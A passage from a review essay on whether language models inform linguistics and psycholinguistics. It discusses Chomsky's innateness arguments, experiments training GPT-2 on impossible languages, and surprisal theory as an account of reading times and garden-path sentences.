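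Futrell and Mahowald accept that a form of Chomsky's argument survives because models need far more data than children. They respond that attempts to build grammatical structure into networks have made them only somewhat more efficient, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues found. They add that generative linguists have not produced a learner with comparable abilities. This is a fair challenge, but the lack of a rival model is not evidence about how children learn.

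McCoy (2026) raises a different objection in *Not-So-Strange Love*, arguing that the models' success does not particularly favour the rivals of generative linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald connect that success with usage-based theories, in which grammar emerges from the statistics of how people use language, but McCoy points out that a network can also embody a generative theory. In an earlier experiment, McCoy and others trained a network on many artificial languages whose syllables followed such a theory. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, whereas an ordinary network needed 20,000. Children show that kind of efficiency, though syllables are much simpler than sentences. The theory's restrictions acted only as a bias in the network, which could still learn languages that the theory ruled out but needed far more examples to do so.

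Among the other commentators, Raphaël Millière called the article "a compelling middle path", while Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz thought its centrism was an illusion. They also questioned the contrast between hard and soft biases, because every learner is unable to represent some hypotheses. Futrell and Mahowald grant this but think it trivial, since what large networks learn depends mostly on their preferences among the hypotheses they can represent. Philip Resnik doubted that language models are models of the mind at all. Others asked for research on languages such as Icelandic, on speech instead of text, and on models that learn by communicating.

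### The past-tense dispute

Psychologists and linguists had a similar argument in the 1980s. David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to turn English verbs into their past tenses. Like many children, the network went through a stage of producing errors like "comed" for "came". The usual explanation for children's errors was that they had learned a rule, "add -ed", and applied it too widely. The network contained no such rule, so Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children might not need one either.

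Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique of the network in 1988. They argued that it represented words poorly, as unordered collections of three-sound fragments called Wickelphones. They also argued that it went through a childlike stage because its makers had trained it first on ten common verbs and then suddenly on hundreds more, most of them regular.

Pinker and Prince were right that the network was a bad theory of how children learn verbs and that its success depended on choices its designers had made. Rumelhart and McClelland were right that behaviour can appear to follow a rule that nobody built in. Futrell and Mahowald think many readers mistook the faults of Wickelphones for faults of neural networks in general. Later networks did not use Wickelphones, and in 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported that a newer design avoided most of the problems Pinker and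 Prince had found. Chesi concludes, more favourably to the generative side, that these networks gave meaningful results only when their designers chose a suitable architecture.

In 1997, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais made a similar claim about vocabulary (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). They argued that a statistical method for comparing the contexts of words could learn meanings about as fast as children do, without innate knowledge. Piantadosi's argument therefore has precedents in which a program did something that seemed to need innate knowledge or explicit rules. But current models can do much more than those programs. They write fluent prose, while Rumelhart and McClelland's network handled only verb endings.

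### What changed in the claim of innateness

Generative linguists chose the question rule as a test long before anyone tried it on a language model. Chomsky proposed it in 1971, and Crain and Nakayama later tried it on children. In 2015 Martin Everaert and colleagues, including Chomsky, also wrote that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right structures. Large models have since learned many patterns of this kind without having such structures built in.

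The claim that nobody could learn such grammar from examples without innate rules has therefore lost the most support. It is false for a learner with a very large amount of text, because language models have learned the grammar that way. Whether a learner could do it with only as many words as a child hears is still open. Models trained on that amount score near chance on Chomsky's questions, which is a reason for caution on both sides. Their scores show that today's networks can't learn the grammar from so few words, but they don't show that a child needs innate grammar to do it.

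Work on large networks also suggests that an innate bias could be weaker than previously thought. A child might be able to consider the linear rule and still come to prefer the structural one, as Ahuja's networks did, rather than being unable to consider it at all. This is a more precise alternative to Chomsky's account, and it could become sharpening in the sense used here, but so far it has produced no new finding about children. Ahuja's networks did better when they had to predict the statements as well as the questions, which suggests where to look for one. If children learn in a similar way, those who hear more statements like "The man who is tall is happy" should master the questions earlier, even if they hear no more of the questions.

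Part of the apparent agreement comes from looser uses of the word "innate". If it covers any bias that a learner starts with, every untrained network has innate biases, and nobody in the dispute has ever denied that learners have them. McCoy says that training on many artificial languages gives a network a version of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's name for the innate knowledge of language. But the network learned this from examples, in an earlier stage of training. That stage may be a reasonable stand-in for evolution, but Chomsky originally claimed that people have a specific endowment for grammar, and softer or more general biases do not show that he was right.

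The meaning of "usage-based" has also broadened. For many usage-based linguists, usage includes what speakers are trying to do with their words and how listeners respond. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues objected in their commentary that a model trained only on text finds patterns in what people have written without taking part in any exchange. Futrell and Mahowald largely accept this. The models' success supports the idea that the statistics of language contain a great deal of grammar, but it provides little evidence about whether children get their grammar from conversation.

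## Languages that no human community could speak

One of Bolhuis and colleagues' objections was that models can learn languages no human community could speak. Linguists call these impossible languages, and a typical example has a rule that counts words. English marks a singular subject on the verb, as in "he cleans". An invented language could instead put the marker four words after the verb. A programmer could write this rule in a few lines, but no known language has one like it. Chomsky attributes this to an innate preference for rules based on phrases, which he also used to explain how children form questions.

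In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. If so, a model's success with English would reveal little about people. Futrell and Mahowald reject the argument and compare it to a familiar complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the planets' movements. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so their accuracy did not show how the planets really move.

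These critics cited only one experiment, a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on unnatural text, such as partly reversed sentences. The networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

### Altering English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They took the BabyLM text, about 100 million words of English, and altered it by rule in 12 ways. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on each altered version and on three controls that stayed close to ordinary English, using five different random starts for each. Each network went through the text 10 to 12 times.

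The table shows what some of the rules do to "They clean his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens ("books", "he" and "lf"), and most of the rules move tokens instead of whole words.

| Rule | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle: a new order for every sentence | his . very he They messy lf books clean |
| Fixed shuffle: one order for each sentence length | They messy . lf his very books clean he |
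| Shuffle within groups of three tokens | his They clean books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | They his messy he . clean very books lf |
| Marker four words after the verb | They clean his very messy bookshelf P . |

Other rules reversed all or part of each sentence.

To make the version with the counted marker, the researchers first removed the verb's ending, so that "cleans" became "clean" and only the marker showed whether the verb was singular (S) or plural (P). In the control, the marker comes straight after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf." In the altered version, it comes four words later, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P." Adding another adjective would give "They clean his very messy old P bookshelf", where the marker interrupts an unrelated phrase.

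The main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)] / n).

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. The controls had the lowest perplexity. The random shuffle was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the shuffles within groups, which were easier when the groups were smaller. Reversed text was much closer to its control, and the counted markers made little difference.

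Markers are such a small part of the text that a network could predict them badly and still have a good perplexity. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the markers' surprisal. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p. For example, after "They clean", a network trained on the control might give P a probability of 1/2 and "his" a probability of 1/64. Their surprisals are then 1 and 6 bits, and the difference of 5 bits shows how strongly the network predicts the marker there. All the networks learned to predict the marker in the right place, but those trained on the control predicted it most strongly throughout training.

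The researchers then used causal interventions to see how the networks chose between S and P, copying activity from sentences with plural subjects into matching sentences with singular ones. Information about the subject moved through the networks in much the same way in all three versions. It stayed at the subject's position for about the first three layers, then moved to the last token before the marker. The networks trained on the control learned to do this sooner. So GPT-2 can learn a rule that counts words, seemingly with the same mechanism it uses for the natural rule.

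### Two readings of the result

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think these results count against the models. By their reading, only two kinds of altered English, the random shuffle and the fixed shuffle, were clearly harder to learn, and several others were almost as easy as the original. The random shuffle had no order to learn. The fixed shuffle used a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, so a network had to learn many languages at once. Bowers and Mitchell add that, by the "no free lunch" theorem, any learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so GPT-2 was bound to learn some languages badly. They think its success on other impossible languages is enough to show that it doesn't learn as people do.

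Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, reply that every altered version was harder than English. Both sides describe the results fairly accurately, but Futrell and Mahowald emphasise the direction of the differences, while the other side emphasises their size.

Bowers and Mitchell are right to set aside the random shuffle. Nine different tokens can come in 362,880 orders, and even a perfect learner could not predict which one a random shuffle would produce. But the other alterations are reversible, so a perfect learner could give each altered sentence the same probability as the original and have no higher perplexity than on English. When a network does worse on these versions, the reason must be how it learns. The shuffles within groups are also hard to dismiss as many languages at once, because each uses one order throughout. Bowers and Mitchell could still argue that an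 arbitrary order for ten tokens is more complicated than an order for three.

Kallini and colleagues suggest a different explanation, information locality. In human languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together. A model that learns nearby connections more easily will have trouble with a shuffle that scatters these words, but less with a reversal, which keeps neighbours together. The results roughly fit this explanation, but if it is right, the study is less relevant to Chomsky's claim, which was about phrases rather than distance.

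Tim Hunter made an objection of this kind in 2025, arguing that the study had not compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the control, the marker comes straight after the verb, so a rule that counts words could also place it there, with a count of zero. GPT-2 may have done better on the control just because its rule counts zero words instead of four.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object to ranking impossible languages at all. They point out that linguists have no solid theory of what is impossible, and argue that one structure found in no language cannot be more absent than another. This is a good objection to treating the ranking as a scale of impossibility, but it does not affect the narrower finding that GPT-2 learns some versions more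 slowly than others.

### Other languages and larger models

Later studies repeated the experiment in other languages. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences. Throughout training, each real language had a lower perplexity than all its altered versions, except that Italian with every pair of neighbouring tokens swapped had a slightly lower perplexity than real Italian. That difference was not statistically significant.

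In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier for the model to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). It was easier in eight of the nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two when it reversed the whole sentence and only two when it swapped the first and third tokens.

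The studies disagree most about reversal, and its effect probably depends on the training set-up. Ziv and colleagues split text into words differently from Kallini and colleagues and, unlike them, didn't raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could change the result, but argue that a useful measure of learning should not be so sensitive to them. The computing time they report also suggests that they trained only one network per version. Their count treats tiny and large differences as equal, and many of the learning curves almost coincided. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which also used one training run per version, reports a much larger effect, with a final error of 0.83 for English and 1.81 for reversed English.

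Both multilingual studies found that perplexity does not cleanly separate real languages from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 than English shuffled in groups of three. Children learn Russian, so a language's perplexity can't directly measure whether people could learn it.

McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested locality separately from the other properties of English. They interleaved several sequences to make artificial languages with six symbols. In these languages, the last one to eight symbols carry no information about the next one, so a network has to look further back. GPT-2 learned more slowly when the useful symbols were further away, but it came within 1 per cent of the best possible score on every language, so its bias towards nearby connections is soft. A network that fills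 in blanks using the symbols on both sides learned these languages as easily as the control languages. The bias may therefore come from predicting one symbol at a time, which would make it relevant to people, who also hear words in order.

GPT-2 is also very small by current standards. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained larger models on altered versions of about 10 million words of BabyLM text. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an altered version than on its control.

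| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every other token first | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |

The largest model learned the counted marker almost as well as the natural one, but Llama and Qwen had already read trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they knew English before they saw the altered version. A child who heard only the altered version would not have that help. The results therefore show that a model that knows English can adapt to an impossible version of it, but not that a large model would learn one equally easily from scratch, which would support Chomsky more strongly.

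### Would people pass?

Nobody can raise a child on an impossible language, but researchers have taught impossible rules to adults. In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), Musso, Moro and colleagues scanned German speakers' brains while teaching them some rules of Italian or Japanese. They also taught invented rules that used the same vocabulary but broke the principles Chomsky's theory treats as universal. Some of these rules required counting words. As people learned the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a region at the front of the brain that is important for language. It did not increase in this way for the invented rules.

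The adults' answers matter as much to the dispute about models as the brain scans, which have received most of the attention. According to Futrell and Mahowald, people learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. A test that disqualifies a model for learning an impossible language this well would also disqualify these adults.

Chomsky's defenders can reasonably reply that his claim concerns children learning a first language, whereas these adults already spoke German and could have treated the invented rules as puzzles. The difference in Broca's area fits that reply, though it doesn't prove it. The same reply limits what critics can conclude from the larger models, Llama and Qwen, which had also learned a language first. The closest comparison with a child is a network trained from scratch, and for most such networks, at least the heavier shuffles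 are harder to learn than real languages.

People and models may also differ in a way that learning rates do not show. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 processed natural and counted markers in much the same way. Brain scans of people, however, showed different activity for real and invented rules. The comparison is loose because scans show where activity changes, while interventions on a model show what produces its answers. Still, it is better evidence for Chomsky's side than the learning curves are.

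### From pass or fail to a pattern

*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes a different use for these experiments. Researchers would train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and state how those biases might correspond to human ones. They would then redesign the models to better separate the two kinds of language, and repeat the process. They would treat learning as a matter of degree, and cases where models differ from people would be as useful as cases where they agree. Futrell and Mahowald support the proposal as a move from a "litmus test" to a "research program".

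A sceptic could see this as abandoning a test after disappointing results. In 2024, Kallini and colleagues said in advance that Chomsky's claim would gain support if GPT-2 learned the impossible languages as well as English, and would be in doubt if it didn't. Mixed results followed, and Futrell and Mahowald now say that a model can be informative even if it learns impossible languages. If every outcome counts as informative, the research programme can't easily fail. Redesigning models until they reject impossible languages is also circular if that rejection is the only evidence of success. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) already uses Kallini's altered languages to judge whether a special first stage of training makes a model's preferences more human.

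On the other hand, the pass-or-fail test came from the critics. They claimed that language models cannot distinguish possible from impossible languages, and a single reliable difference, such as GPT-2's trouble with reversible shuffles, is enough to refute so general a claim. The 2024 study had also already arranged its languages on a continuum and called for comparisons between different kinds of model, so the proposal was not simply a response to the later results. If adults can learn an impossible version of Italian, the original test was too crude for people as well.

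The new question is better, but researchers who adopt it can no longer conclude that models share human biases just because they do better on English than on altered English. That advantage is real for some alterations and weak or unstable for others, and much of it may reflect distance between words. To learn about people, researchers need to use a model's pattern of successes to predict something they can check in human learners.

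Word order inside noun phrases is a promising place to start because psychologists can teach people small artificial languages with different orders. Jennifer Culbertson and Elissa Newport found that people learn such a language more easily if adjectives and numbers are on the same side of the noun. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text with rearranged noun phrases, such as "books three the fantastically interesting", an order found in no known language. The model's perplexity was no worse than on orders that real languages use. But when the researchers compared pairs of sentences, models trained on unattested orders were less reliable at assigning higher probability to the order they had learned. The researchers ran this test in only four languages, so this evidence is tentative.

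Researchers could also test Hunter's distinction in people by teaching one group of adults to put a marker four words after the verb and another to put it after the whole object ("his very messy bookshelf"), with the same average distance in both languages. The two groups should learn equally fast if only distance matters, but the second should learn faster if people prefer rules based on phrases. Kallini and Potts suggest weakening a model's memory to make it more like a person's, and the same experiment would show whether the weakened model then has the same difficulties as people.

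## Prediction as a theory of human reading

The linguists who trained GPT-2 on altered English used surprisal to measure how well the model predicted a marker. Psychologists use surprisal to explain how long people take to read a word. A word with probability p in its context has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. Suppose that after "The children went outside to", the word "play" has a probability of 0.25 and "paint" a probability of 0.01. Their surprisals are 2 bits and about 6.6 bits. Surprisal theory holds that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, so if each bit adds 2 milliseconds, people should spend about 9 milliseconds longer on "paint".

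Surprisal is logarithmic, so halving a word's probability always adds one bit of surprisal, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.02 to 0.01. If reading time depended linearly on probability, as Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg argued in 2021, the first change would affect reading time 25 times as much as the second. The largest study so far supports the logarithmic relationship.

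### From grammars to language models

The theory is older than today's language models, though it also began with language technology. In 2001 John Hale proposed that the probabilities from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, would predict reading times. He believed that people use rules of grammar directly as they read.

In 2008 Roger Levy explained why surprisal should measure effort. On his account, readers keep many possible continuations of a sentence in mind, each with a probability. If the continuations that begin with "play" have a total probability of 0.25, a reader who reaches "play" drops all the others and multiplies the probabilities of the remaining ones by 4 so that they add up to 1. The size of this update is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is the surprisal of "play". Levy's theory needs no separate repair step, unlike the theory Lyn Frazier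 and Janet Fodor proposed in 1978, in which readers settle on a structure early and repair it if it turns out to be wrong.

To test the theory on ordinary text, researchers need a probability for every word. Early studies got these from grammars or by counting pairs and triples of words in large collections of text. Language models can supply them for any text. Researchers then fit a statistical model such as

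reading time = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × position + b₃ × surprisal + error,

and measure how much better it accounts for the data than the same model without surprisal. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites a test in which surprisal predicted reading times in 11 languages.

As the tool improved, the theory attached to it became vaguer. Hale had chosen a grammar because he thought readers use one. Cotterell (2026) points out in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* that most later papers used whichever kind of network was in fashion, without arguing that it resembled a reader. By 2021 some neuroscientists were treating the tool's objective, predicting the next word, as the brain's objective too. This resembles the step from tools to theories that Gigerenzer described.

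### Fitting models to brains

Martin Schrimpf and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). They gave 43 language models the same sentences and stories that people had read or heard while researchers recorded their brain activity. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of each model's internal activations to the brain's response to most of the material. They then used the same weights to predict the response to the rest, and correlated the predictions with the recordings. Because the recordings are noisy, they divided this correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation possible.

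On one set of brain scans, the best models came close to that ceiling. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to fit the brain data better, but their scores on other language tasks were unrelated to fit. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain processes language.

In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported more direct evidence. Nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons listened to a half-hour podcast. The researchers could use GPT-2's internal representation of each word to partly predict the patients' brain activity from just before they heard that word. They concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, continually predicts the next word and then registers how surprising the actual word is.

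Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth offered another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* To predict text well, a network has to pick up many useful features of language, such as what words mean and which noun is the subject. A brain that uses those features for understanding would resemble the network even if it predicted nothing. They found that other properties also went with a good fit to the brain, at least one of them more closely than skill at predicting the next word. Within a single model, the layers best at prediction fitted the brain less well than other layers did. These findings remove much of the support that Schrimpf and colleagues' correlation gave to the prediction theory, though the brain may still predict.

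The fit may also be less impressive than it looked. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Elliot Murphy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nima Hadidi and others, who attribute many of these results to fragile methods and overlooked factors such as a word's position in the text. If brain activity drifts over the course of a passage, any model that encodes word position will predict some of that activity.

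Murphy and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study that James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki published in *eLife* in 2025. Thirty people read 108 sentences designed to separate the meanings of the words from who did what to whom. Two such sentences might be "The dog found the hiker" and "The hiker found the dog", which contain the same words but describe different events. Transformers matched the brain's responses better than models that ignored word order, but significantly worse than models built to represent the relations between the words. When a transformer fits brain responses to ordinary stories well, the fit may therefore come largely from word meanings, because few stories contain pairs of sentences like these.

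### Better predictors, worse fits

If readers' expectations match the statistics of text, a model that predicts text better should also predict reading times better. The first comparisons found this, but Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 models from three families, with up to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people reading stories one word at a time and eye movements from 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model, with about 125 million parameters, fitted both sets of data best, and the fit got steadily worse as the models got larger.

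The larger models mispredicted reading times mostly on nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, and so a very low surprisal. People read names more slowly than common nouns, perhaps because a name brings so much to mind.

How well a model predicts human reading times also depends on how much it was trained. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, reports that most models of current size fit best after about two billion tokens and then drift away from human expectations. Even the best-fitting models have had far more text than a typical reader, since two billion tokens would take well over a century at the rate young children hear words. Having read more than any person therefore does not by itself explain the drift.

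Researchers have looked for faults in the data and in the models' training that might have produced the result. In 2025, the reading times in one of Oh and Schuler's two data sets, the Natural Stories Corpus, were found to be shifted by one word. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, ask why surprisal had seemed to work so well on data that paired it with the wrong word. The question is awkward for the many studies that used the corpus, but part of the answer may be that difficulty with one word often slows people down on the next. The newspaper data did not have this fault and showed the same trend. The models might also have read the test passages during training, but *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) cites work in which the trend persisted after researchers removed those passages. *Surprisal from Larger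 Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain scans.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times in ordinary text mostly reflect very simple statistics, such as how often a word follows the one before it. They counted sequences of one to five words in collections of up to trillions of tokens and compared the resulting surprisals with the eye movements of 470 readers. Surprisals based on single words and pairs correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the sequences got longer. Early in training, language models make predictions similar to those based on counts of word pairs and triples. Across three families of models, those whose predictions were most similar to such count-based predictions also fitted reading times best.

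Michaelov and Levy attribute this to how fast people read. The eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs more than 100 of those to prepare the next movement. So it has to start preparing to move the eyes off a word within about 450 milliseconds of when they reached the previous word. At that point it is often still retrieving the previous word's meaning and has hardly begun to fit that word into the sentence. Any prediction made in time to affect that movement may therefore have to rely on something simpler than a full understanding of the sentence.

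The evidence for this is a correlation between correlations, and the researchers did not manipulate what readers knew. They also don't claim that people use only pairs of words. Better language models more accurately predict the N400, an electrical response in the brain 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. Prediction may therefore affect eye movements and later brain responses differently, which a single measure of difficulty would hide.

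### Sentences that mislead

Ordinary text contains few sentences that are hard for grammatical reasons, so psychologists write their own. One example is the garden-path sentence, which leads readers towards the wrong interpretation. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most readers first take the girl to be feeding a lamb. When they reach "was", they have to work out that someone fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity, and the extra time people take to read the sentence without those words is called the garden-path effect.

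Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, measured such effects in 2,000 people. For sentences like the one about the girl, readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words in the ambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal for these words was also higher in that version, as the theory predicts, but only by about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences each bit added roughly 2 milliseconds, so surprisal predicts an effect of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. An earlier version of the paper, *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (2023), reports that surprisal also failed to predict which kinds of garden-path sentence would be hardest.

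A defender of surprisal theory could reply that GPT-2's expectations differ from a reader's. A person may be able to keep only one or two interpretations in mind, while a network can keep many, including the right one. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with networks that predict both the words of a sentence and its grammatical structure. This let them limit the number of structures, k, that contributed to a word's probability:

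p(next word) = Σ p(next word | structure) × p(structure), summed over the k most probable structures.

The researchers varied k, the number of structures the networks kept, from 1 to 1,000. Garden-path effects were largest when the networks kept about 2 to 10 structures, but were still far too small. The researchers then restricted the networks to structures in which the girl is feeding the lamb, but even then the networks assigned far too little surprisal to "was". In ordinary sentences, surprisal predicted reading times better when the networks kept more structures, so a single fixed limit on memory could not explain both ordinary and garden-path sentences.

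In the most informative study so far, *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". They separated cases where a reader went on to the next word from cases where the reader looked back. They compared both with predictions from 409 ways of estimating surprisal, using models that differed in design and training.

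When readers moved on from "was", surprisal came close to predicting how much the ambiguity had slowed them down. It did not explain how often they looked back or how long they spent rereading. This held for all 409 estimates, so a badly chosen model is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers conclude that prediction accounts for the routine work of building a sentence's structure, but that finding and correcting a mistake takes separate effort.

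Many of the readers who moved on may have happened to have the right interpretation already, in which case surprisal explains those cases less well than it appears to. But that would not explain the rereading. The result supports something like Frazier and Fodor's repair step and indicates more precisely when readers need one.

### A theory that could fit anything

A researcher could rescue surprisal theory by training a language model on the reading times themselves. Ryo Yoshida and colleagues did this in 2026 and obtained a model whose surprisal reproduced garden-path effects. Cotterell proves that, under mild conditions, such a model always exists. Let d(w) be the difficulty of a word w in some context, and define its probability as

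q(w) = exp(−d(w)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−d) over all the words that could come next. Then −log q(w) = d(w) + log Z, so surprisal equals difficulty plus an amount that is the same for every word in that context.

For example, suppose "play" and "paint" are the only possible words, with difficulties of 1 and 3. Their probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.12. Using natural logarithms, their surprisals are 0.13 and 2.13, which differ by 2, just as the difficulties do. The same calculation would work if "play" were the harder word. A theory that allows any language model is therefore compatible with any reading times.

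Cotterell compares this to the old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is empty if "fittest" just means "those that survive". Biologists answered it by tying fitness to an organism's physical traits, which they can study separately from how many offspring it has. Surprisal theory had a similar safeguard while researchers assumed that the right model was the one that best predicts text, because they could identify that model without looking at reading times. Oh and Schuler's result undermines that assumption.

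Researchers may still be able to identify the right model from what psychologists know about memory. Richard Futrell and others proposed in 2020 that readers predict from an incomplete memory of the sentence so far. Michael Hahn and colleagues developed this idea by working out which words a reader with limited memory should keep in memory to predict best. Three experiments with people supported their model's detailed predictions about sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. The model's probabilities still came from GPT-2, so only part of the account rests on facts about people.

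Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think there is a more basic problem, because models with similar surprisals can compute them differently. They compared three small models with people's completions of sentences such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The final probabilities from two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92. But the probability of likely words rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia, while in GPT-2 it jumped at the end. So researchers can't infer from the probabilities alone how a system computes them. Levy's version of the theory was about the expectations themselves, so this result isn't evidence against it.

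### Attention as a model of memory

Some researchers use the internal workings of a language model to study the memory processes that surprisal leaves out. To understand "The key to the cabinets is rusty", a reader has to recall the subject, "key", on reaching "is". In a theory that Richard Lewis and others set out in 2006, the reader finds the subject in memory using cues from the verb, such as the cue that the subject is a noun. "Cabinets" also matches some of the cues, so it can interfere with recalling "key".

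Soo Hyun Ryu and Lewis noticed in 2021 that attention heads in a transformer do something similar. When a head processes a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Ryu and Lewis measured how widely a head spreads its attention by the entropy of these weights:

H = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the weight on the i-th earlier word. If a head at "is" puts 0.9 of its weight on "key" and 0.1 on "cabinets", the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If it divides its attention equally between them, the entropy is 1 bit. Ryu and Lewis found that entropy varied in ways consistent with the interference that psychologists see when people process subjects and verbs. Oh and Schuler later found that such measures helped to predict reading times in ordinary text even after they had taken GPT-2's surprisal into account.

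A transformer can access thousands of earlier words that a reader would have forgotten, as engineers did not design attention as a theory of memory. In 2023, William Timkey and Tal Linzen addressed part of this mismatch by building a network with a single attention head, which limits how much it can retrieve at once. The network showed several of the interference effects found in people. Because a psychological theory guided the network's design, researchers can test that theory with experiments on people as well as by fitting reading times.

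Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips want more work of this kind. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, they argue that predicting how hard a word will be does not describe the mental steps a reader takes. They compare surprisal theory to a 1960s theory that a sentence is harder if Chomsky's grammar needs more operations to produce it. That theory got some comparisons right, but psychologists now treat it as a warning against relying on one overall measure of difficulty.

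One of Nair and Phillips's examples concerns who did what to whom. A reader may see "the customer that the waitress had" or "the waitress that the customer had", and "served" fits the first much better. Experiments by Wing-Yee Chow, Phillips and others suggest that people's predictions hardly reflect this difference at first, but do when there is more time before the verb. A language model gives "served" a single probability in each context, however long the reader waits. Nair and Phillips prefer models that represent the steps in making a prediction, and cite one from 2026 that predicted reading times about as well as a language model of similar size.

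Futrell and Mahowald accept that similar behaviour does not show that language models and people go through the same steps, a point that depends on the distinction between levels of analysis. But they think language models can give researchers ideas about what the human steps might be, and they mention later work by Ryu and Lewis that relates transformers to human working memory. Nair and Phillips would probably agree that this is worth testing, since they too suggest using language models as parts of more detailed theories.

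### Did the tool improve the theory?

Hale and Levy proposed their theory as an account of human reading years before transformers existed. The theory already implied that each bit of surprisal adds the same reading time in easy and difficult sentences, which Huang and colleagues later showed to be false. By the standards used here, this is a clear case of sharpening. Researchers learned that prediction explains much of how readers move forward through a sentence, but not why they go back. They needed language models to measure that difference so precisely, because the measurement depends on good estimates of what a reader would expect.

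The stronger claim, that the brain's main task in understanding language is to predict the next word, has much weaker support. Neuroscientists had proposed for other reasons that brains make predictions, but much of the evidence for this claim came from the success of networks that engineers had chosen to train on next-word prediction. Schrimpf and colleagues tested many models, but most of those that fitted well had learned by predicting text, so it was hard to tell whether they fitted well because of prediction or because they had learned a great deal about language. A better test would compare networks that know the same amount about language, only some of which learned it by prediction.

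## What counts as understanding

A language model's surprisal can help predict how long people take to read a word, whether or not the model understands the sentence. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language, and part of their disagreement is about what "understand" means.

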